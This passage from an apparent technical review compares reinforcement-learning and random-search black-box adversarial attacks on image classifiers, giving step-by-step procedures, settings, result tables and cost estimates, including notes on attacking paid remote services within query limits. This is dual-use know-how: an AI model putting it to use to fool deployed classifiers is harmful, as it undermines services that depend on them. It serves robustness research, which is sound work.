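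The update-to-data ratio is the number of updates per new sample. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy algorithms keep it at 1 to avoid overfitting, but ratios of about 20 have become popular. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20 for the critic on simulated control tasks. With higher ratios, agents needed fewer samples to learn every task, but training time grew almost in proportion to the ratio. At a ratio of 1, learning became unstable on two tasks, probably because the critic learned from new data too slowly as the buffer grew. Robotics researchers also accept longer training in order to use fewer samples, since trials on real machines are expensive. *SLAC* (2025) combines a high ratio with smaller training batches, which worked better against overfitting than the usual remedies.

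A high update ratio is risky because the policy moves towards actions with high predicted value, including untried actions whose value the critic overestimates. *MAD-TD* (2024) reports that this overestimation grows with the update ratio and links it to unstable learning. RIBA avoids part of the problem because its one-step critic does not bootstrap. Its policy can still move towards a region where the predicted reward is too high, but the next query then tests a perturbation from that region, and the critic learns the true reward.

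### RIBA step by step

RIBA is a simplified version of soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues. It searches each image separately and in one-step episodes, so neither its policy nor its critic needs a state as input. The policy is a normal distribution with a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour perturbation. The critic has one hidden layer of six units and about 18,400 weights, compared with roughly 820,000 in AutoAttacker's critic.

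The attack works as follows:

1. Try five random perturbations and store them with their rewards, which are log margins.
2. Draw a proposal δ = μ + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise.
3. Query the classifier at clip(x + ε · tanh(δ), 0, 1), which is always within the L∞ budget. Stop if the label is wrong.
4. Otherwise, add δ and its reward r to the replay buffer.
5. Update the critic Q 40 times on batches of 400 from the buffer, to reduce the squared error (Q(δ) − r)².
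6. Update the policy 120 times using the critic, then return to step 2. Give up after 10,000 queries.

The last step uses no queries. Each policy update draws a batch of 650 proposals from the current distribution and follows the critic's slope at those points. The critic therefore scores 78,000 proposals for each one sent to the classifier.

The critic has six hidden units, so its slope at any point is a weighted sum of only six patterns of 3,072 numbers, one per unit. It can therefore represent only a few ways in which pixel values jointly affect the reward. Krone and colleagues chose a very small network because predicting a single reward is a simple task. They don't report testing other network sizes or numbers of critic updates, so it is unclear how much either choice contributes.

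RIBA also adapts to an individual image much faster than AutoAttacker could. Its learning rate is 0.02, compared with 0.00005 for AutoAttacker's actor. Both attacks use optimisers of the Adam family, which typically move a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update. In the 120 updates between one query and the next, a mean in RIBA's policy can move by about 2.4, which is enough to take a pixel value from no change to 98% of the budget. A weight in AutoAttacker's actor could move by only about 0.005 over a 100-step episode, although many weights affect each pixel, so the actor's proposals could change by more than this suggests.

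AutoAttacker's replay buffer slowed its adaptation further because it mixed results from many images. Suppose the buffer held 100,000 earlier steps and each update drew a batch of 64, a size that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do not give. Over a 100-step episode, the agent would draw 6,400 stored steps. On average, only about three would come from the image it was attacking, so it would depend almost entirely on what it had learned from other images. RIBA stores only results from the current image.

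### Keeping the proposals varied

Reusing data works only if the data vary. AutoAttacker may have stalled because its proposals became too similar. The proposals varied because of added noise, which decreased whether or not the agent had made progress.

Soft actor-critic makes variety part of the policy's objective. RIBA's policy minimises

J = E[α log π(δ) − Q(δ)]

where π(δ) is the probability density of a proposal. The second term favours proposals with high predicted rewards. The first favours a policy with high entropy, the average of −log π(δ), which measures how spread out its proposals are. The temperature α sets the balance between the two.

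For a normal distribution, −log π(δ) contains ln σᵢ for each pixel value. A small step that reduces J therefore changes each mean and spread in proportion to

Δμᵢ ∝ E[∂Q/∂δᵢ]

Δσᵢ ∝ α/σᵢ + E[ξᵢ · ∂Q/∂δᵢ]

The mean follows the critic's average slope. The α/σᵢ term pushes the spread outwards, more strongly as the spread shrinks. If the critic's slope is the same everywhere, the second term in Δσᵢ averages zero, so the spread grows and the policy keeps exploring. If the predicted reward peaks sharply at one value, that term is negative and the spread can narrow.

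A fixed temperature would be hard to choose because rewards differ in size between images and change during an attack. Haarnoja and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a target entropy and adjusting α automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy falls below the target and lowering it when the entropy is above. This suits RIBA, whose log margin may start near −9 on an image the classifier labels with high confidence and near −1 on one it labels with low confidence.

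The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) describes as a heuristic. For RIBA it would be −3,072. Krone and colleagues used −3 instead, after the three colour channels, and the average number of queries fell from 306 to 107. Since −3 is the higher target, it requires more variety. The entropy of a normal distribution is 1.42 + ln σ per dimension, so a typical spread at the target is

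σ = exp(−3,072/3,072 − 1.42) = 0.09

σ = exp(−3/3,072 − 1.42) = 0.24

With a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, a typical random change near the original pixel value is therefore 0.7 of a step at the lower target and 1.9 steps at the higher one. The larger changes produce larger differences in reward, which probably make the critic's slope easier to learn.

The number of channels has no special role in this calculation. A target of −30 would give almost the same spread, because it too is close to zero once divided among 3,072 values. Krone and colleagues report only two targets, so a higher one might work better, but it could also leave the search too random. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) found this problem in tasks with discrete actions and addressed it by gradually lowering the target during training.

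RIBA also differs from ordinary soft actor-critic in where it measures entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues measure it after tanh has squashed the actions, which adds a correction:

log π(a) = log π(u) − Σ ln(1 − tanh²(uᵢ))

Here u is the action before squashing and a is the action after. In Krone and colleagues' formulas, RIBA measures entropy before squashing. If the mean for one pixel value is 2 and its spread is 0.24, the change to the image stays close to 96% of the budget, and the noise moves it only about a fourteenth as much as it would at a mean of zero. In ordinary soft actor-critic, this would lower the entropy by about 2.65 for every such value, making a target of −3 hard to meet with many values near the limit. RIBA's entropy measure doesn't include this loss, so its policy can push pixel changes close to ±ε, where Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L∞ perturbations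 usually lie, and still meet its entropy target.

Evidence from robotics supports using a random policy. Haarnoja and colleagues describe DDPG, AutoAttacker's algorithm, as extremely difficult to stabilise because of how its deterministic actor and its critic interact. In their experiments, DDPG made no progress on three of the hardest simulated tasks, including a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, while soft actor-critic learned all three. However, the two algorithms differ in more than the entropy term, and Krone and colleagues did not run RIBA without it. The difference between 306 and 107 queries shows that the amount of variety affects RIBA's speed, but not whether more variety would have helped AutoAttacker.

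### How much each setting mattered

Krone and colleagues tested RIBA's other settings as they had tested the log reward, by changing one at a time. They finally chose five starting samples, a target entropy of −3 and 120 policy updates.

| Setting | Value | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Target entropy | −3,072 | 306 |
| | −3 | 107 |
| Policy updates per query | 20 | 120 |
| | 60 | 115 |
| | 120 | 107 |
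| | 160 | 108 |
| Random starting samples | 1 | 110 |
| | 5 | 107 |
| | 10 | 110 |
| | 20 | 115 |

Increasing the number of policy updates from 20 to 120 saved only 13 queries. Krone and colleagues warn that too many updates train the policy on increasingly outdated information, but the rise from 107 to 108 queries at 160 updates could easily be chance. They did not test making only one update per query, as AutoAttacker does, so their results don't show how much AutoAttacker lost by doing so.

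The number of random starting samples made little difference to the total number of queries, because extra samples reduced later queries by nearly as many. The attack needed an average of 109 further queries after one sample, 102 after five and 95 after twenty. Going from five samples to twenty added 15 queries at the start and saved only seven later.

All the versions in the table succeeded on every image. The lowest success rate in any test was 99%, when Krone and colleagues removed the logarithm from the reward. With a limit of 10,000 queries, a poor setting therefore slowed the attack but rarely made it fail. A limit of 100 queries, like AutoAttacker's, would make some of those slower attacks fail, especially at the target entropy that took 306 queries on average.

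### Results against random search

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack in untargeted attacks on three networks. For ResNet-18, they used all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (0.031). For each of the two ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, they used 1,000 correctly classified images and a budget of 0.05. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another instead of scanning the image with small filters.

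| Network | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
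| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA clearly beats SimBA on all three networks, but it beats Square Attack on both median and average queries only on CIFAR-10. On ViT-B/16, its median is 23% lower than Square Attack's but its average is 52% higher, because it needs many more queries on some difficult images. An attacker with one image and a limit of about 100 queries would probably prefer RIBA, but Square Attack would be better for attacking all 1,000 images, since it used about 107,000 fewer queries in total on its successful attacks.

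On Inception-v3, Square Attack's median query count is less than half of RIBA's. The averages differ by only 18 queries, which may be chance, since ten unusually hard images could account for the difference. These averages exclude failures, and RIBA had eight while Square Attack had four. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the averages to 317 for RIBA and 260 for Square Attack.

Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better on images that are hard to attack. On the hardest 5% for Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries with a median of 1,484, while Square Attack averaged 2,779 with a median of 2,442. If the hardest 5% means about 50 successful attacks for each method, RIBA averaged about 142 queries on the remaining images and Square Attack averaged about 86.

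However, the figures for the hardest images also omit failures, at least for RIBA, whose average and median are inconsistent with eight failures counted at 10,000 queries each. Including each method's failures would raise the averages to roughly 3,200 for RIBA and 3,300 for Square Attack, which removes most of the difference. Square Attack also has the higher success rate at the full 10,000 queries, so RIBA's advantage on hard images applies at intermediate query limits.

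Krone and colleagues say Square Attack starts fast on Inception-v3 because its opening stripes suit convolutional networks, and progresses more slowly on ViT-B/16 because the stripes work badly on transformers. The stripes may be only part of the reason. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced them with random starting values on ResNet-50, the median rose from 11 queries to 26 and the average from 73 to 91. That median is still well below the 102 queries on ViT-B/16. The attack's squares may also work less well on ViT-B/16, since they too exploit the small filters of convolutional networks.

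The comparison may favour RIBA on CIFAR-10. Krone and colleagues tuned all its settings on ResNet-18, the network where it clearly wins, but ran the other attacks with their suggested settings. Square Attack has one main setting, the share of the image that its first squares cover. On ResNet-50, it averaged 73 queries at the recommended share of 5% and fewer than 140 for shares from 1.25% to 40%. Tuning that share for ResNet-18 might have reduced RIBA's lead of 40 queries, but nobody has reported testing this. However, RIBA kept nearly all its CIFAR-10 settings on the ImageNet networks and still came close to Square Attack, so its success does not depend on careful tuning for each target.

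### What the saved queries cost

Krone and colleagues give no running times, so it is unknown how long RIBA's extra computation takes. Its networks are small, and a rough count gives fewer than ten billion arithmetic operations per query, which a modern graphics card can perform in well under a second. Square Attack does almost no computation beyond running the classifier, so it may finish sooner when the classifier runs on the attacker's own machine, as it does when researchers test a network's robustness.

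At the $2.40 per thousand predictions that Clarifai once charged, the 40 queries per image that RIBA saves on CIFAR-10 would cost only about ten cents. The saving matters more to someone attacking many images, or to someone the service would block after a certain number of queries.

If each request to the service is slow, RIBA can save time by submitting several of its independent proposals together. Batches of eight reduced the average number of requests from 107 to 24, but raised the total number of queries to about 190. With batches of 64, RIBA needed 13 requests and about 830 queries. NES can also submit in one batch all the noise images it uses to estimate a gradient, although Krone and colleagues call batching a unique property of RIBA. SimBA and Square Attack have to wait for each answer before making their next proposal for an image.

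## Policies trained on many images and applied to new ones

RIBA discards its policy, critic and stored results each time it moves to a new image. An attacker who kept one policy and trained it on thousands of images could begin the next attack with good proposals instead of random ones. In the most direct test of this idea, by Domico and colleagues, trained agents clearly beat untrained ones and sometimes beat Square Attack. But training takes so many queries that an attacker would probably need to attack tens of thousands of images to save as many queries as the training used.

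### One network for every image

A per-image search looks for the best perturbation of a single image. A trained policy has one set of weights θ, and training chooses the weights that give the highest average reward over many images. If R(x, δ) is the reward for adding perturbation δ to image x, and the policy proposes μ(x), then

average of R(x, μ(x)) ≤ average of max R(x, δ) over δ

because on each image the policy can at most equal the best perturbation. The size of the gap depends on how much the images have in common. If one perturbation fooled the classifier on every photograph, a single network would lose nothing. If every photograph needed its own pattern, the network would have to infer that pattern from the image, which is about as hard as predicting the classifier's gradient.

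A real search does not find the best perturbation either, because it runs out of queries. The trained policy should do better for the first few queries, when a fresh search has no information about the image. The search may do better later, because it keeps learning what works on that image while the policy's weights stay fixed.

### Training the agent

Domico and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. The agent attacks training images for a set number of steps before each update. PPO judges each action by its advantage, which combines the critic's one-step scores from that action onwards:

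Aₜ = dₜ + (γλ)dₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²dₜ₊₂ + …

Each d is one such score, r + γV(s′) − V(s). With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the weights shrink by about 6% per step, so the advantage depends mainly on the next 17 steps or so. PPO then adjusts the policy to raise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) · A)

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.020, the policy gains nothing by raising it above 0.022. This stops one noisy batch from changing the policy too much. The permitted range narrows to zero over the course of training, and so does the learning rate.

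The revised version of the paper dates from November 2025 and appears in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Each agent made 1,200 policy updates. The agents attacked three kinds of network (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16) on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The researchers then tested the agents on images not used in training. As before, each step changes five values by at most 0.05, and the Max Loss version has an L2 budget of 0.3.

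Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that budget allows a change of only 0.0054 to each, or 1.4 brightness steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, RIBA could change every value by eight steps, which gives an L2 length of up to 1.74, nearly six times as much. RIBA's 100% success rate is therefore not evidence that it would beat these agents under their smaller budget.

### What an untrained agent achieves

An agent that keeps only helpful changes can succeed without learning anything, if it has enough queries. In the first version of the paper, which shows how often this happens, Domico and colleagues ran ten untrained policies and ten trained for 5,000 episodes on 100 images each. Each action changed three values by at most 0.01, the Max Loss budget was 0.5, and the target was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

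| Attack | Policy | Success rate | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Loss | Untrained | 59.1% | 1,001 |
| Max Loss | Trained | 75.0% | 554 |
| Min Norm | Untrained | 60.7% | 961 |
| Min Norm | Trained | 86.6% | 608 |

The untrained Max Loss agents reached nearly four-fifths of the trained agents' success rate. Most of the attack's success in this test therefore came from the acceptance rule and the large number of attempts allowed. With the same budget, training still raised the success rate by 16 percentage points and cut the median number of queries by 45%. The true reduction in queries may be larger, because the medians cover only successful attacks, and the trained agents' successes probably include harder images.

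Min Norm gained 26 points, but some of that gain came from larger perturbations. Its average distortion rose to 0.48 over training, while Max Loss's stayed at about 0.37. Min Norm sets no limit on distortion, so an agent can raise its success rate by learning to distort images more.

AutoAttacker had no acceptance rule. It kept every change to the image, whether or not the change helped, so a poor policy could undo its own progress. An acceptance rule might have raised AutoAttacker's success rate even if its networks had learned nothing, though probably not to 59%, because AutoAttacker stopped after 100 steps and the untrained agents needed a median of about 1,000 queries when they succeeded.

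The policies also worked on new images. In ten trials, Domico and colleagues compared success rates, queries and distortion on 100 training images and 100 unseen ones, and found no significant difference on any measure (p-values from 0.20 to 0.92). A test of this size could easily have missed a gap of two or three percentage points, but it would have detected a large one. The agents had evidently learned something about the classifier or the dataset rather than just memorising images.

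It is less clear how much the policies used the input image. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs tend to be near the middle, so a policy could improve just by changing central pixels more often. One way to test this would be to train a second policy that receives the same blank input for every image. If it did nearly as well, the original policy would mostly have learned a better fixed distribution for random search.

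Training helped less in the revised version, where it reduced Max Loss's queries per success by at most 16.9%. This may be partly because the actions were larger. In the first version, an action had an L2 length of at most 0.017, so using up the budget took more than 800 accepted actions if each changed different values, but only 29 if they kept changing the same values in the same direction. A policy could therefore save hundreds of queries by learning to return to values that had worked. In the revised version, about seven full-sized actions on different values use up the budget, so a policy can save far fewer queries this way.

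### The comparison with Square Attack

In the revised version, Domico and colleagues compared their trained agents with Square Attack, Bandits and HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, while the agents receive class probabilities, so beating it is weak evidence of the agents' strength. Square Attack is the most demanding comparison because it receives the same scores as the agents and had already beaten Bandits on ImageNet networks.

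The paper's headline result is that its attack has 17% more success than Square Attack and uses 31% fewer queries. These figures match a single case, the Min Norm agent's attack on a VGG-16 network trained on SVHN.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.48 | 273 | 0.30 |
| Max Loss | 0.60 | 255 | 0.30 |
| Min Norm | 0.65 | 186 | 0.42 |

The 17% is a difference in percentage points; in relative terms, Min Norm's success rate is 35% higher than Square Attack's 0.48. However, Min Norm's perturbations were also 40% larger on average, and larger perturbations make any attack easier. In the first version of the paper, for example, Max Loss's success rate kept rising as the researchers raised its budget from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.42, Square Attack would presumably also have had a success rate above 0.48.

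Max Loss is a fairer comparison because its distortion equals Square Attack's. It still beats Square Attack on this network, by 12 points and with 7% fewer queries, but it does worse on some of the others. A trained agent can therefore beat a well-designed random search at equal distortion, but not reliably, even after more than a thousand policy updates.

The agent may perform worse because it makes scattered changes, which also made Square Attack several times slower under an L∞ budget. A policy that chose the position, size and colour of squares would start with the random search's advantage, and learning could then improve on it.

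### When training pays for itself

The comparison above counts only the queries that the agent makes after training. An attacker who trains on the target has to recover the training queries through savings on later images:

break-even number of images = training queries / queries saved per image

Domico and colleagues do not report how many queries training took in total. Suppose the agent makes 2,048 queries before each policy update, the default in Stable-Baselines3, the software library they used for the first version. The 1,200 updates then take about 2.46 million queries. On the SVHN network, Max Loss used 18 fewer queries per success than Square Attack, so the attacker would need about 137,000 images to save as many queries as training used.

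That calculation leaves out failed attacks, which use the most queries because they run to the limit. If the limit is 1,000 queries and the figures of 255 and 273 are averages over successes, an attack uses an average of 0.60 × 255 + 0.40 × 1,000 = 553 queries with Max Loss and 0.48 × 273 + 0.52 × 1,000 = 651 with Square Attack. The saving grows to 98 queries per image, and the break-even point falls to about 25,000 images. The attacker never breaks even on networks where Square Attack succeeds more often and uses fewer queries per success.

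Some of the training queries would not be wasted, because the agent produces adversarial images while it trains. An attacker who wanted those images anyway should count only the queries beyond what Square Attack would have used on them. This could considerably reduce the number of queries attributed to training, since the untrained agents already succeeded on about 60% of images in the first version.

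An off-policy algorithm might reduce the number of queries further by reusing old ones, but training it on many images could bring back the problems AutoAttacker had with its critic.

### RLAB's 100% success rate

A group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise developed RLAB, a trained attack with much better reported results, in a series of papers from 2022 to 2025. In *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper of February 2023, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues report fooling ResNet-50 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images with an average of 169 queries.

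Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Divide the 224 × 224 image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to each patch in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class moves. Do the same for removing noise that earlier steps added.
3. Rank the patches by these effects. The agent receives the rankings, the class probabilities and the distortion at the last four steps.
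4. The agent picks a number N from 1 to 8. The attack adds noise to the N + 1 most promising patches and removes it from the N patches where it does least good.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. A clean-up stage then removes as much noise as it can without restoring the correct label.

Removing noise lets the attack correct earlier mistakes, which SimBA cannot do. The 2025 version by Sarkar and colleagues lets the agent choose the two numbers separately and also offers blur, brightness changes and dead pixels in place of noise. The agent is a dueling deep Q-network, which separately estimates the value of the state and the extra value of each possible action, then combines them. The researchers trained it on 80% of the validation images and tested it on the rest.

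RLAB achieves its 100% success rate without a fixed perturbation budget. It keeps adding noise until the label changes or it reaches 3,500 steps, and the researchers measure the distortion afterwards. Success stayed at 100% when they enlarged the patches to 32 × 32 pixels, but the average L2 distortion rose to 63, equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 42 brightness steps. With dead pixels, the success rate was also 100%, and the largest distortion was 21.

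With Gaussian noise and small patches, the perturbations were small. Sarkar and colleagues report in 2025 that the largest L2 distortion was 4.74, so every image would have passed the usual limit of 5 after clean-up. However, the distortion figures are not entirely consistent. The average for 2 × 2 patches is 4.03 in the 2023 paper and 2.48 in the 2025 paper, but the results for the four larger patch sizes are identical in both, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a better agent.

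The query counts are a bigger problem. An image of this size contains 12,544 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, and a classifier returns one set of probabilities per image, so testing every patch takes 12,544 queries. The researchers describe this scan as a fast parallel operation on a graphics processor and use "steps" and "queries" almost interchangeably, so their 2025 figure of 178 queries appears to count steps. If each step includes one full scan, an average attack submits about 2.2 million images to the classifier, which would cost about $5,400 at Clarifai's old price. A limit of 3,500 actual queries would end the attack during its first scan.

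*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, another 2023 workshop paper by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, reports an average of 60 queries against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 256 such patches, so by the same reasoning the true number is about 15,000, compared with 107 for RIBA on a different network. RLAB is still usable for testing a classifier on one's own machine, where a scan takes little time, but it is an inefficient attack on a remote service.

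Most of the attack's effectiveness also comes from the scan, which is a finite-difference estimate of the gradient with one measurement per patch. In a control experiment, Sarkar and colleagues replaced the agent's choice of N with a fixed, tuned number. The attack then took 210 steps instead of 169, and the average distortion was 5.62 instead of 4.03. This simple rule was already a strong attack when combined with the same scan, and learning reduced the steps by about a fifth and the distortion by more than a quarter.

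### Training in two phases

Training one network on many images can also favour easy images, since they supply most of the successes. *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma and Feng, 2025) describes QTRL, which counters this by storing the images on which the agent failed and returning to them at intervals. This focuses training on the images the shared policy handles worst. It also increases the total number of queries used in training, because attacks on difficult images take longer and often fail again.

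QTRL trains its agent in two phases, first to fool the classifier and then to hide the perturbation as well. Ma and Feng observed that as the probability of the target class rises, the altered image's structural similarity to the original falls, so a reward that combines the two gives the agent conflicting goals. They therefore reward the agent only for the attack in the first phase. In the second, they start from the perturbations it has learned and add a reward for visual similarity. Domico and colleagues' Min Norm agent faces the same conflict in a single reward, and it had difficulty reducing distortion and queries together.

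Like the agent of Kang and colleagues, QTRL's agent works on an autoencoder's compressed code. Each action raises one entry of the code by a fixed amount α, lowers it by α or leaves it alone. A code with m entries therefore has 3m actions, but m of them change nothing. As a result, a third of the agent's random choices during exploration leave the image unchanged, which a single "do nothing" action would have avoided.

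Ma and Feng's QTRL uses a double deep Q-network, in which one network selects the best next action and another estimates its value. This reduces the overestimation that occurs when a single network does both. They tested QTRL on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report success rates similar to those of leading attacks, with substantially fewer queries. If an attacker has to train on the target, the break-even rule applies to both phases and to the repeated attempts on failed images.

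### Surrogates and learned random search

An attacker can also reuse experience without querying the target at all. A surrogate is a network that the attacker owns and that performs the same task as the target. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, combine one with a search much like SimBA:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image, to find the direction that most helps the leading wrong class against the correct one.
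2. Try a fixed step in that direction, then in the opposite one, shrinking the result to fit the L2 budget. Keep the first step that improves the target's scores.
3. If neither helps, try another surrogate. If none is left, use gradients of random mixtures of a surrogate's class scores until one of them works, then return to step 1.

The random mixtures still search a small space. For Inception-v3 they span at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, instead of 268,203.

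With a single ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the attack fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of 2,000 images, with a median of 6 queries. It succeeded on 99.85% of images against ResNet-50, with a median of 4 queries, and on 98.6% against Inception-v3, with a median of 18. Without the random mixtures, success with this one surrogate fell to 58.6% on VGG-16 and 38.3% on Inception-v3. With four surrogates, gradients alone reached 98.7% and 80.2% on the same two models.

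These query counts are low partly because the attacks were allowed large perturbations, with an L2 limit of about 12 for VGG-16 and 16 for Inception-v3, compared with 5 in *Square Attack*. They are still far below any that reinforcement learning has achieved on ImageNet. This fits the earlier calculation by Cheng and colleagues that, on a large image, a weakly accurate guess at the gradient is worth more than 100 random samples. A surrogate provides such a guess for every new image, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning has to learn similar information from rewards.

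The surrogates were similar to their targets because all the networks were public models trained on ImageNet. Lord and colleagues take no position on whether real attackers would have both a surrogate and the target's class scores. A surrogate for a private classifier trained on unusual data would be harder to obtain and probably less accurate.

Another approach is to learn the distribution from which a random search like Square Attack draws its proposals. Yatsura and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, choose the distribution's settings ω to maximise the average final loss over many images x and many classifiers f:

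maximise E[L(f, x, y, ξ)] over ω

where ξ is the perturbation that the random search finds within its query limit. They adjust ω by stochastic gradient descent on classifiers available for training, then apply the attack to new images and new classifiers that permit only a limited number of queries.

The learned search keeps adapting during an attack by using a record of which proposals helped, which contains information about the current classifier and image, to choose the next ones. This combines experience from earlier attacks with the per-image adjustment that a fixed distribution lacks. The search is also meant to work on classifiers it has never encountered, whereas Domico and colleagues' tests on unseen images used the classifier that the agent had trained on.

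Neither method needs training queries to the target, so the attacker benefits from the first query saved. Training a policy on the target makes most sense when the attacker has no similar classifier to learn from, has plenty of suitable images, and can submit millions of queries without being blocked.

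## When the classifier returns only a label

RIBA and the trained agents of Domico and colleagues learn from class probabilities, which show how close each failed proposal came to fooling the classifier. A predicted label alone doesn't show this. Reinforcement learning can still help an attacker who sees only labels, mainly when it makes a small decision within a search that already works without it.

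### Why the reward is flat

In the earlier cat example, the probability of "cat" fell from 0.90 to 0.72 and then to 0.45 before the label changed. If the classifier had returned only labels, all three answers would have been "cat", and the agent would have had no basis for choosing one change over another.

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a loss computed from scores changes smoothly as the image changes, but the same loss computed from labels is a step function, with one value wherever the classifier is right and another wherever it is wrong. NES compares two queries that use the same noise image with opposite signs. If both return "cat", the difference is zero and so is the update. A policy gradient without such pairs does no better, because with a constant reward c its estimate is c/σ times the average noise image, which is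 only noise.

Random proposals of a realistic size almost never change the classifier's label. Cheng and colleagues tried 300,000 random directions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at about the average L2 distortion of their own attack. They found adversarial images for 2% of MNIST images and 10% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, they tried 480,000 random directions and found none. An agent that started with random proposals of this size could therefore use hundreds of thousands of queries on one image without any change in its reward.

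### Distance as the reward

The usual remedy is to start on the other side of the step. Brendel and colleagues introduced this approach in their Boundary Attack, and most later label-only attacks follow the same outline:

1. Find an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it is from the original. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of the target class works for a targeted one.
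2. Move it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where the label is about to change back.
3. Step in some direction that stays on the wrong side, then move towards the original again until the image is back on the boundary.
4. Repeat step 3, so that the image travels along the boundary and gets closer to the original.

Binary search returns the image to the boundary in few queries. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and halves it, so ten queries narrow an interval of length 10 to about 0.01.

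The attacker now has a number that changes gradually, the distance to the original. Cheng and colleagues define it for each direction θ from the original image x:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the classifier mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖

Opt-attack looks for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial image in that direction. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attack can estimate the slope of g from random directions, as score-based attacks do with the loss. But measuring g(θ) even once takes a search with many queries, and on ImageNet the attack needed an average of 237,342 queries to reduce the L2 distortion to 3.11.

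HopSkipJump instead uses one query per direction. From a point on the boundary, it tries many small random steps and records which of the resulting images the classifier mislabels. It then estimates the gradient by averaging the steps, after reversing those that did not cause a mislabelling. If the boundary is nearly flat and the number of steps n is much smaller than the number of image values d, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about 0.8 · √(n/d), compared with √(n/d) when the classifier returns scores. The factor of 0.8 is √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. An attacker who sees only labels therefore needs only about 57% more samples for an equally good estimate, as long as the image is on the boundary. Many of the extra queries in label-only attacks are probably used to return to the boundary after every move and to follow the long route along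 it.

### Policy-Driven Attack

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate directions, starting from scratch at each new point. In *Policy-Driven Attack*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a policy network to predict the direction. The state is the current image on the boundary, and the action is the direction of the next step. The network outputs a mean direction, with one number for each value in the image, and the attack draws further directions from a normal distribution around it.

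The policy network contains a classifier h of its own, and its output is

g(x′) = ∇h_wrong(x′) − ∇h_right(x′) + b

Here x′ is the current image, h_right is the network's score for the correct label, h_wrong is its score for the label on the other side of the boundary, and b is a learned correction. If h matches the target near the boundary, the output is the target's gradient. The policy therefore resembles a surrogate that learns from the target's responses. Yan and colleagues also tested U-Nets, a standard design for turning one image into another, in place of this policy. The average distortion after 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.64 to between 0.87 and 1.02, but the difference had almost disappeared by 25,000 queries.

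Measuring each direction by binary search would take too many queries, so the attack uses a coarser test:

1. Step a short distance δ in the mean direction, return to the boundary by binary search, and record the reduction in distance, l.
2. Draw 25 directions around the mean.
3. For each one, step δ from the current image, then move towards the original until the distance equals the current distance. Query the classifier. If it gives the correct label, the reward is 0.
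4. Otherwise, move closer by a quarter of l and query again. The reward is 2 if the classifier is still wrong and 1 if it is right.
5. Update the policy with the basic policy gradient, then move the image.

Suppose the current distance is 5. A direction earns a reward of 1 if it would not increase the distance, and 2 if it would reduce it to 4.9 or less. The agent cannot tell whether a direction with a reward of 2 reaches 4.9 or 4.2, but testing a direction takes at most two queries. If all 25 directions earn zero, the rewards again don't distinguish between them, and the attack doubles the spread of its next proposals.

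Yan and colleagues also show that the gradient is not the best direction. Suppose the boundary is flat, the original lies 3 units below it, and the current image is on the boundary 4 units to one side, so the two are 5 units apart. A step of length 1 along the gradient, straight up, followed by a return to the boundary, reduces the distance to 4.24. Tilting the step about 48 degrees towards the original's side reduces it to 4.01. Anyone who knows the gradient could calculate this tilt, so it is not in itself a reason to use learning. The policy also does not receive the original image, so it can learn the tilt only indirectly.

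### Pre-training and results

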